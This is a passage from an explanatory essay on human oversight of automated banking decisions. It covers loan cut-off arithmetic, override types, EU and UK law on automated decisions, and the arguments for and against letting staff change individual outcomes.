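# Human oversight of automated decisions in banking: when to allow audit but not intervention

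## How banks automate decisions and where people can step in

An automated decision in banking is one that software makes and carries out without a person deciding the outcome. Lenders use software to approve or refuse credit, card issuers to block payments that look fraudulent, and trading firms to place orders. People still choose the data, build the models, set the rules and answer complaints. This involvement is usually called human oversight, though some people can change what the system does while others can only check afterwards what it did.

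People disagree about how widely banks should grant the power to intervene in automated decisions. Some think a person should be able to reverse any decision that matters. Others think staff should leave individual decisions alone and auditors should check them later. A middle position is that people should control the system as a whole and look only at selected cases. Each view depends on where in the process a person could act, which is easiest to see with a consumer loan.

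### From application to notice

When someone applies online for a personal loan, the lender first collects their income, rent and employment details from the form, their past borrowing and missed payments from a credit reference agency, and perhaps the history of their current account.

A model uses these data to predict the chance that the borrower will default, or fail to repay as agreed. The lender or a supplier builds the model from records of past loans. The traditional tool is a scorecard, which adds up points for each characteristic of the applicant. A common newer one is gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI uses reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which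 regulates conduct in British finance.

Applicants pass the system's first check if their predicted chance of default is below a cut-off. Policy rules then apply, and these can exclude even an applicant who is very unlikely to default. For example, a lender may refuse anyone under 18, anyone whose identity it cannot confirm, or anyone whose repayments would exceed a set share of income.

The outcome is an approval or a refusal, though some lenders also set a referral band, a range of scores within which a person decides. The lender then sends the customer a notice with the outcome and, where law or its own policy requires them, the main reasons. A complex model makes those reasons harder to supply. The Bank of England found that 81% of firms using AI in 2024 used some method of explaining their models. The most common, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence.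 This ranking cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused. Shapley values, which 64% of the firms used, come closer because they can show how much each input contributed to a single prediction.

### Where the cut-off comes from

The model does not determine the cut-off. It follows from what the lender stands to gain and lose. Take a lender that receives 10,000 applications a month, earns £500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £5,000 on each default. Write p for an applicant's chance of default. The expected profit from approving is then

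(1 − p) × 500 − p × 5,000 = 500 − 5,500p

A refusal earns nothing, so the lender should approve whenever this sum is above zero, which happens when p is below 500/5,500, or one in eleven (about 9.1%). Of every eleven loans made exactly at that cut-off, ten on average earn £500 each and one loses the whole £5,000, so the lender breaks even.

The lender expects to make an average of £280 on an applicant with a 4% chance of default and £5 on one with a 9% chance, but to lose £325 on one with a 15% chance. The cut-off depends on the terms of the loan. If the lender earned £700 on a repaid loan, it could accept a default risk of up to about 12.3%.

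All of this assumes that the predictions are accurate on average, so that about 5 in every 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% default. If true risks were one and a half times the predicted ones, every loan with a predicted risk between about 6.1% and 9.1% would have an expected loss, even though the system had applied its rule correctly. A single default by a borrower with a predicted risk of 8% doesn't show that the decision was bad, since about 8 in 100 such borrowers should default. To find the error, someone has to compare predictions with results across many loans.

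### Five points at which a person can act

An intervention is any act by which a person changes, stops or replaces what the system would have done. A person can intervene at five points in the lender's process.

1. Changing the inputs. Before the system decides, an employee corrects a monthly income of £240 to £2,400 because the applicant left off a zero. The same access lets an employee inflate an income until the application passes. The outcome then looks like the system's own, which makes this kind of intervention hard to spot.

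2. Overriding one outcome. An employee replaces the system's result in a single case and leaves the system as it was.

3. Stopping the system. A stop control halts all decisions or a class of them, such as every application that comes through one broker. It is a blunt tool. If the example lender stops its system for a day, about 330 applicants wait, most of whom have nothing to do with the problem.

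4. Revising the model. Staff retrain it, move the cut-off or rewrite a policy rule, and the change affects every later applicant. Change control is the procedure by which a bank tests, approves and introduces a new version. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England, 87% of respondents reported change management among their data practices, but for 71% it was a general procedure with nothing specific to AI.

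5. Deciding an appeal. After a refusal, the customer asks a person to reconsider, perhaps with new documents. The customer starts this process, whereas an override begins with the bank's own staff.

A low-side override approves an applicant whom the model would decline, and a high-side override declines one whom it would approve. The names come from scorecards on which a high score means low risk, so a low-side override approves someone who scored below the cut-off.

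The usual reason for a low-side override is soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data. For example, an applicant has a predicted risk of 12%, largely because of two missed payments. She tells a loan officer that she was in hospital at the time and has paid on time since. The officer finds this credible and puts her risk at 6%. Approving her gains the bank an expected £170 if the officer is right and loses it an expected £160 if the model is right, so the override makes sense if the officer's estimate is correct in at least about half of such cases.

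High-side overrides have different stakes. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk at 5%, but an officer suspects a forged payslip and puts it at 30%. Refusing the loan gives up an expected profit of £225 if the model is right and avoids an expected loss of £1,150 if the officer is right. The officer needs to be right only about one time in six for the lender to break even on such refusals, so a fairly weak suspicion can justify a refusal on the lender's finances alone. That calculation leaves out the harm to honest applicants who are refused a loan.

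Employees who have the power to override a system may also fail to use it well. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. If an employee agrees with the system 200 times in an afternoon, the list of approvals and refusals will be the same whether they examined every file and found nothing wrong or examined none of them.

### What "closed to intervention" means

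A decision is closed to intervention if no one can change the outcome of the individual case while the system is deciding it. This rules out overrides, and also edits to the inputs of a pending application, because an employee who can edit the income field can change the outcome.

The other three interventions remain available. Managers can stop the system, staff can revise it for later applicants, and a customer can appeal after the decision is made. An applicant who made a mistake on the form can submit a new one. Under closure, a lender can still send certain applications to a person by a rule it fixed in advance, because the system never decides those cases.

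Stopping or revising the system can be a way to override a single decision. A manager who halts the system because it is refusing hundreds of sound applicants is using a stop control. Halting it for ten minutes to keep a friend's application from failing is an override, and so is changing a policy rule just before a favoured customer applies and reversing it just after. A bank that wants closed decisions must therefore also restrict who can stop or revise the system, and for what reasons.

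### Audit without intervention

A decision can be audited if an independent person can later establish the outcome, which system version and data produced it, and whether the system and staff followed the rules. To make this possible, the bank needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the decision and any human actions that affected it.

Auditing requires permission to read, while intervening requires permission to write. A bank can grant either permission without the other, and it has a good reason to give them to different people, because an auditor who can also change outcomes may end up checking their own work. The table gives an illustrative case of each combination.

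| | Staff can change the outcome | Staff cannot change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to audit** | An underwriter can reverse a mortgage refusal, and the bank records who did so and why. | Software alone decides small personal loans, and an independent reviewer later re-runs a sample. |
| **Not open to audit** | A branch manager can lift a payment block by telephone, and nobody records it. | A supplier's fraud filter rejects card payments, and the bank can neither release one nor find out the cause. |

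Few people defend the bottom row, but firms can drift into it. In October 2026 the FCA published its observations of AI use at regulated firms. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and when risks emerged they had no clear route for escalating a problem or challenging a decision. Some also lacked a structured approach to testing and approving their uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability.

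### How much is automated now

The best public figures for the United Kingdom come from surveys in which firms describe their own systems. In the 2024 survey, to which 50 UK banks contributed, the Bank of England and the FCA found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. Of those, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Decision-making was fully autonomous in 2% of all uses.

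These are shares of uses, so they don't measure how many customers receive a decision from software. The example lender's credit model, which handles 120,000 applications a year, would count as one use, and so would a tool that sorts staff email. The figures may also omit fixed rules, such as one that blocks any transfer above a certain sum. Such a rule makes automated decisions all day, but a firm might not regard it as AI and so might not report it.

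The Bank of England and the FCA published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% two years earlier. *AI In Financial Services* (2026), from the legal publisher Legal 500, cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

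The 2026 survey had a particular focus on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps using tools and are usually built on a language model. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the findings, gives figures for the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. About 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement. The 2% reported in 2024 was a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the matching figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

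DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of these firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. This figure covers only agents, not scoring models like the one in the loan example. A bank may let such a model approve thousands of loans a month while keeping agents away from customers altogether.

Firms also put more effort into checking systems before launch than after it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists human approval and pre-deployment review among the widely reported controls. According to DIGIT, only around half of the full respondents reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic review. The error in the faulty model described earlier becomes visible only once loans have had time to go bad, so staff who do not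 monitor results would have no reason to stop or revise the model.

Outside suppliers also make systems harder to revise. They provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for those they had bought. A bank without that understanding can usually switch off a bought system, but it may have to wait for the supplier to change how the system makes decisions.

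Regulators expect software to take more actions itself. The FCA's *Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. At roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025, participants from some banks and insurers argued that AI agents challenge the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", a person who takes part in each decision. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system may do.

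## The case for letting a person reverse any decision that matters

Many regulators think that when software makes a decision that matters to someone, a person should have the power to reverse it, and European law partly adopts this position. The bankers and insurers who questioned the human-in-the-loop at the Bank of England's roundtables were arguing against this view.

Supporters first argue that a model uses only the data it receives, so it treats two applicants with the same data alike. The example lender, whose cut-off is about 9.1%, would refuse all of 100 applicants with a predicted default risk of 12%, even though 88 of them would have repaid if the predictions are accurate. Some of those 88 could show why they are safer than predicted, like the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital. The lender could add a field for hospital stays, but other applicants will have explanations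 that nobody thought to ask about.

Supporters also believe a bank owes its customers a hearing. A refused mortgage can determine where a family lives, and a frozen account can stop someone paying the rent. People in that position want to explain themselves to someone who can change the decision. A hearing can help even when the refusal stands, because the customer learns the reason and can correct an error in the data or prepare a better application.

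Someone must also answer for the outcome. Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, told bankers in Mumbai on 11 August 2026 that a bank is responsible for its decisions, whichever vendor or algorithm it used. "We cannot say that it is the model that decided it," he said, according to ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026). He wanted banks to design their systems from the start so that people could explain decisions, intervene and, where necessary, override them.

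Malhotra also warned of herding. If a few suppliers provide most banks' models, one model's bias can spread through the whole system. If that model misjudges an applicant, every bank may refuse her, and an employee who can reverse the decision may be her only route to a loan.

He wanted human oversight wherever an error could seriously harm a customer or raise concerns for financial stability, but he did not ask for a person to oversee every decision. He made these remarks in a speech, which did not itself bind banks.

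Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, made similar demands in May 2026. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She wanted checks at numerous points in a long chain of AI processes as well as at the end. If software misreads a payslip at the start, for example, every later step may work correctly and still produce the wrong answer.

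Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in identity checks and fraud detection, but wanted banks to keep at least a minimum of "human on the loop", which usually means that someone watches the system and can step in. The two officials were discussing different tasks, but Otaegui's minimum is close to the view that people should control the system and see only selected cases.

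### What European law forbids and allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes part of this argument a legal right. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that the article applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

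The article gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which might suggest that it matters only when someone objects. The CJEU instead read it as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender that wants software to decide alone therefore needs one of these exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer.
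- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The customer has given explicit consent.

A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.

Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not cover a loan refused to a company or a trade between two banks. It also sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or union membership. A lender that reads applicants' current accounts could find such data in a union subscription or a payment to a clinic.

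Lenders and their critics can disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A lender with 10,000 applications a month can argue that it could not offer instant loans without automation. A critic can reply that bank staff made these decisions for decades, so automation is merely convenient. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to settle the point in lenders' favour by letting the exception apply even where a person could have made the decision. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards (EDRi, 2026).

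The change has not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, mentions no amendment to Article 22. When the firm published the summary on 24 November, the Council and the European Parliament could not begin negotiations because Parliament had not adopted its own position. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form, though a final deal could change it.

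### When a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

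The CJEU rejected that defence. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender draws so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the lender generally could not do so because it lacked the information.

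Suppose a lender buys scores from an agency and asks its officers to sign off on every case. Of 3,000 applicants with low scores, the officers refuse 2,950. If they refuse them mainly because of their scores, the agency is making automated decisions despite the officers' signatures. The agency then needs an exception under Article 22 and must offer the safeguards.

The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Its ruling concerned a score that one firm passes to another, so it left open the case of a bank whose officers follow the bank's own model. The same reasoning about influence could apply there, but the gap in protection would be smaller because the bank has the model and can explain it. Officers may also agree with a score because they have read the files and found it right, but the bank would need evidence of what they examined to show this.

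### What the customer must be able to understand

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know its basis. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good.

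An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give a woman "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the CJEU's press release, the court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked what the company had to do in practice.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information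 on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

A general ranking of the model's inputs would be little help to the applicant who had been in hospital. If the lender instead told her that without the two missed payments her predicted risk would have been 7%, below the cut-off, she would know to explain those payments and could bring a letter from the hospital. The ruling makes such an informed appeal possible, though it does not oblige the lender to change its decision.

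### Powers for the bank's own staff

The GDPR gives rights to customers, while the EU's AI Act (2024) requires powers for the people who oversee a system. The Act classes as high-risk any AI system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, apart from those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, whoever supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

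- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 adds duties for the bank that uses the system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A bank that builds its own scoring model will generally have both sets of duties.

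These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in an amending law. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists that law as in force from 27 July. The start date for credit scoring, one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, is now 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported that date for Annex III uses during the negotiations.

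Article 14 does not require anyone to check each loan, so a bank could comply with a system that its staff can override but rarely do. To insist that an employee use this power, a refused customer would have to rely on the GDPR, not Article 14.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a lender may generally let software alone make a significant decision without relying on one of Article 22's exceptions. The lender must tell customers about such decisions and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

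The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. A firm judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. An officer who signs refusals without reading the files would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

Under British law, as under the SCHUFA ruling, a signature alone therefore doesn't count as human involvement, but the consequences differ. A lender whose human involvement turns out to be nominal has acted unlawfully in the EU unless an exception applies, whereas in Britain it can usually continue to automate as long as it provides the safeguards.

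### Review before a decision and review after it

Customers can exercise their rights under both the GDPR and the British Act after a decision has been made. For example, software can refuse an application one day, and an employee can reconsider it the next. A lender that works this way doesn't let employees intervene while the software is deciding, but it still offers "human intervention" in the legal sense, which includes an appeal. However, the reviewer must be able to change the result, as European data protection authorities state in their guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in 2018.

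The timing of a review affects both the workload and the number of errors a reviewer can find. Suppose the example lender refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every refusal before it goes out would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about seven full-time employees. Reviewing only appeals would take 50 hours if 5% of refused applicants, or 200 people, appealed. But if 80 of the refusals were mistaken and those applicants were as likely to appeal as the others, only four of the mistakes would reach a reviewer on average.

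Appeals also miss mistaken approvals. Applicants who forged their payslips have no reason to complain about being approved, and neither do those who don't yet realise they can't afford the loan. An officer who can reject applicants the system has approved, known as a high-side override, could stop these loans before the bank pays them out.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection within the EU's own institutions, describes oversight during a system's operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can step in before the output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). How much this matters depends on the decision. An applicant for a personal loan may lose little by waiting a day for an appeal, but a buyer whose bank blocks a house payment may lose the house.

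The table applies these laws to several closed designs. It covers only the GDPR, the AI Act's rules on credit scoring and the British data protection rules, and other banking laws may add duties.

| Design | GDPR | AI Act, from December 2027 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides personal loans, and nobody can change the result before or after. | Not permitted | Very hard to reconcile with Article 14 | Not permitted |
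| Staff cannot change a pending application, but a reviewer can reverse a refusal on appeal. | Permitted if an exception applies | Open to argument | Permitted, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| The lender adds a referral band in which an officer decides. | Same rule for the automated cases; cases that the officer genuinely decides fall outside Article 22 | Still open to argument for the automated cases | Same rule for the automated cases |
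| Software blocks suspicious card payments, and a customer can appeal afterwards. | Permitted, but needs an exception if the effect is significant | Outside the credit-scoring category | Permitted, with safeguards if the effect is significant |
| Software places the bank's own trades, and no one can change an order. | Outside Article 22 | Outside the credit-scoring category | Outside these rules |

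The main uncertainty is whether the AI Act allows a lender to bar every override of a pending application. On a strict reading it does not, because staff must be able to set aside the output "in any particular situation". A bank could answer that the Act requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that "reverse" covers a change made on appeal. The strict reading fits the wording better, since a power to disregard an output seems to mean little if the bank must act on the output first. The courts have not settled the question because the duties are not yet in force. A bank that bars overrides of its lending decisions now might have to allow them in December 2027.

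### Can reviewers do what the law expects?

All these rules assume that a person with the power to correct a decision will tend to improve it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenged that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot perform the oversight the policies require. They may defer to a faulty system or override a sound one for bad reasons.

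Green thought such policies could be harmful as well as ineffective. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because people expect someone to catch its errors. When nobody does, the blame can fall on the employee at the end of the process rather than on the managers who bought the system. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption. He was writing about governments, but a bank faces the same problem if it launches a weak model because loan officers are supposed to check it.

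Letting reviewers reverse decisions does not always reduce mistakes, as the example lender shows. Suppose its reviewers examine all 4,000 refusals, including the 80 mistaken ones. They correct half of the mistakes, or 40, but also wrongly reverse 2% of the 3,920 sound refusals, or about 78. They make nearly twice as many new mistakes as they correct. When errors are rare, review reduces mistakes only if reviewers very seldom reverse correct decisions. Experiments and lending records can show whether real loan officers manage this.

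The EDPS accepts much of the criticism. It quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it well. The EDPS still believes oversight can work if reviewers have competence, time, information and authority.

Competence includes knowing how the model tends to fail. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers past errors during training, because research has found that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias.

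Reviewers need enough time for each case. If the lender gave its 4,000 monthly refusals to two employees who each worked 150 hours a month, they would have four and a half minutes per file. That might be enough to spot an income with a missing zero, but hardly enough to phone an applicant and check what she said about a stay in hospital.

Reviewers need the data behind the decision, the reasons for it and some measure of its certainty. But more explanation does not always help. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A loan officer also needs facts that the model lacked, because someone who sees only the model's inputs can do little for an applicant with an unusual history.

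A formal right to override an algorithm may have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A bank could also discourage overrides by requiring officers to justify them in writing, but not requiring this when they agree with the model.

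The EDPS adds that reviewers need suitable intentions, which depend partly on their employer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019, software generated debt notices by comparing tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review.

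A bank can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. The EDPS suggests having them record their own judgement before they see the system's, or giving some cases to a second reviewer. It also describes how airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A bank could add known errors to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. The bank would learn much less from a high rate of agreement with the system, such as the 95% that an external audit found among police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that predicts the risk of domestic violence.

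This reply only partly answers Green's objection. It describes conditions under which review might work, but does not show that reviewers working under those conditions make better lending decisions. The EDPS itself warns against using human oversight to compensate for a defective system and calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works.

Green also raised the question of blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as a car's bodywork absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with four and a half minutes per file and a manager who dislikes overrides could easily become one. If responsibility lies with the bank, as Malhotra argued, an officer's signature on a bad decision should not excuse the managers who set those conditions.

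## The case for barring changes to individual decisions

A model that makes the same decision for applicants with the same data will refuse some people who would have repaid. Supporters of human review count this as a fault, but opponents of overrides think letting staff make exceptions is worse, because the outcome then depends partly on who asks for one.

Suppose 100 of the example lender's applicants have a predicted default risk of 12%, and officers may approve anyone with a convincing explanation. Twenty applicants phone to argue their case, and officers approve ten of them. Some of the other 80 have equally good explanations but assume that a refusal is final or don't know whom to call.

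An officer who can approve a loan can be bribed to do so. The bank expects to lose £1,150 by lending to an applicant whose true risk is 30%, but the applicant might pay the officer £200 for an approval. The officer may also face milder pressure, such as a branch manager asking a favour for a friend, or a business customer hinting that it will move its accounts if the bank refuses its director a mortgage. An officer who cannot change the outcome can truthfully tell them that she is unable to help.

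Barring overrides also makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a bad decision. When officers can override a model, they can say they trusted it, and its owners can say the officers should have caught the error. If overrides are barred, responsibility falls on whoever approved the model version, the cut-off and the policy rules, and officers can't be made a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had no power to correct.

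Overrides also make it harder to judge the model. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 applicants a 9% risk of default, and 90 of them would in fact default. Officers find 200 of these applicants suspicious and reject them, including 30 who would have defaulted. The bank then sees 60 defaults among 800 loans, or 7.5%, and the model looks too cautious. If managers raise the risk cut-off in response, they will approve people who are riskier than the records suggest. A log of the rejections helps, but the bank never learns whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

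A closed system has a similar gap in its data, since it never lends to applicants whose predicted risk is above the cut-off. A bank can reduce this gap by approving a small random sample of those applicants. Their results are easier to interpret than those of applicants whom officers approved for their own reasons.

### Why a sensible exception can be a bad policy

Most of these arguments assume that officers choose badly or have bad motives. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), a paper about governments, gives a reason to bind even a well-informed decision-maker with good intentions.

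One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build and the government pays. The government makes the best decision available at the time, but society would have been better off with a law against building there.

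Kydland and Prescott also put this formally. In a version with two periods, write x₁ for what people do in the first, π₂ for the policy that the government chooses in the second, and S for how well society does. A government with discretion chooses π₂ after people have acted, so it treats x₁ as fixed. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ would be. The government's calculation therefore leaves out

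(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S)

where the second factor includes any effect that x₁ has on S through people's later choices. Discretion does no harm of this kind when either factor is zero. That happens if people would have acted the same way whatever policy they expected, or if their earlier actions make no difference to the result. Better forecasts would not solve the problem, because the government already takes the future into account. It needs a way to commit itself.

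A lender can face the same problem with borrowers who fall behind. Suppose it has 1,000 loans outstanding and its software refuses further credit to anyone who has missed payments. Without more credit, a borrower in trouble will default and cost the lender £5,000. Lending her another £1,000 would give her a 30% chance of recovering and repaying everything, so the expected loss would fall to 0.7 × £6,000, or £4,200. An officer who overrode the refusal would save the lender an expected £800.

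Suppose borrowers learn that the lender makes these exceptions. If 50 of them get into trouble under a firm rule, the lender loses 50 × £5,000 = £250,000. If the prospect of a rescue makes them less careful and 70 get into trouble, the lender loses 70 × £4,200 = £294,000. That is £44,000 more, even though each exception saved £800. With these figures, exceptions cost more than they save once 60 borrowers get into trouble.

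Telling officers not to make exceptions may not be enough, because they would still have a good reason to make the next one, and borrowers would know it. Removing the override function is a more credible commitment.

The argument is much weaker for the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital. Approving her has almost no effect on how other people behave, because they would not go into hospital to qualify for a personal loan, so the first factor is close to zero. A few applicants might invent a hospital stay, but the lender can ask for a letter confirming it. The case for binding rules is strongest where customers control what qualifies them for an exception, such as how much they borrow elsewhere. They must also know that exceptions exist, and many people who borrow only occasionally will not.

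A binding rule can allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action every time from rules that set out different responses in advance. A lender could, for example, write a rule that ignores payments missed during a documented hospital stay. Every applicant with that explanation would get the same treatment, but the lender would have to anticipate the explanation when writing the rule.

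### A working closed design

To close its decisions on personal loans, the example lender would remove the override function for everyone, including head office. It would also need rules for the other ways in which staff can affect an outcome:

- **Wrong data.** Nobody edits a pending application. If the form gives a monthly income of £240 and the payslip says £2,400, the applicant submits a corrected form with the payslip. An employee who cannot see the score confirms that the two match, and the model runs again on the whole application. The new result stands, and the audit trail keeps both runs.
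- **New versions.** The model, the cut-off and the policy rules change only through change control. One team proposes a change, another tests it on past applications, and a committee approves it. It takes effect for every applicant on a date fixed at least two weeks ahead, which makes it a poor way to help a favoured customer who has already applied.
- **Stops.** A few named managers can halt the system for reasons that the lender has listed in advance. The waiting applications go through the system when it restarts, and nobody decides them by hand.

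A separate team without sales targets could handle the appeals that European and British law require.

MYbank, a Chinese online bank that lends to small businesses, appears to work in a similar way. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, describes MYbank's "3-1-0" model, in which a borrower applies in three minutes and gets approval in one second, with zero human interactions. According to the IFC (2020), the bank uses more than 3,000 variables and has a default rate of 1%.

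A case study from Singapore Management University puts MYbank's cost per loan at 2.30 yuan, or about $0.34, and its approval rates at four times those of traditional lenders. The number of MYbank borrowers grew from 2.77 million in 2016 to 35.07 million in 2020.

These figures show that lending without case-by-case human approval can work on a large scale. They don't show that leaving people out keeps defaults low, because MYbank also has unusually good data, including customers' sales and their repayment records with Alibaba's financial services. A process that normally runs without people may also still let an employee step in.

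### Who defends closure

Some economists have argued for taking discretion away from loan officers. Jeremy Stein proposed in 2002 that large banks should rely on hard information (facts a bank can record and check) because officers' interests may differ from the bank's. After the financial crisis of 2008, others blamed officers' judgement for bad loans and proposed automated lending as a remedy. These arguments support basing loans on recorded data, but not barring everyone from correcting a decision.

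Bankers also disagree about whether models should make decisions without supervision. *Risk.net* reported in *Banks split on human oversight of AI models* that one expert at an industry conference thought models could be trusted to make decisions. Stephen Hsu, who headed model risk management at Pacific Western Bank, opposed leaving them unsupervised and expected regulators to object too.

None of the regulators discussed so far endorses a complete bar on changing individual decisions. The Indian and European officials quoted earlier want people to be able to step in.

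China's 2020 rules on online lending expressly cover loans approved by a model, but the main provisions on models do not bar overrides either. 艾福睿's *《商业银行互联网贷款管理暂行办法》正式发布，影响几何？* (2020), a commentary by a Chinese software supplier, reproduces several of these provisions. Banks must monitor whether their risk models remain effective and stable, and track actual defaults on all loans the models approve. If a bank finds a defect, it must alert the staff who develop and test the model so that they can retest and improve it. The rules also limit possible damage by capping a customer's unsecured consumer credit at 200,000 yuan.

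### What happens when pay rewards volume

Supporters of barring changes to individual decisions can point to a pilot at one of the largest American commercial banks. In 2005 its New England division changed the pay of about half of its small-business loan officers to encourage them to find new customers. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compared the two groups using more than 30,000 applications handled by over 130 officers in 2004 and 2005.

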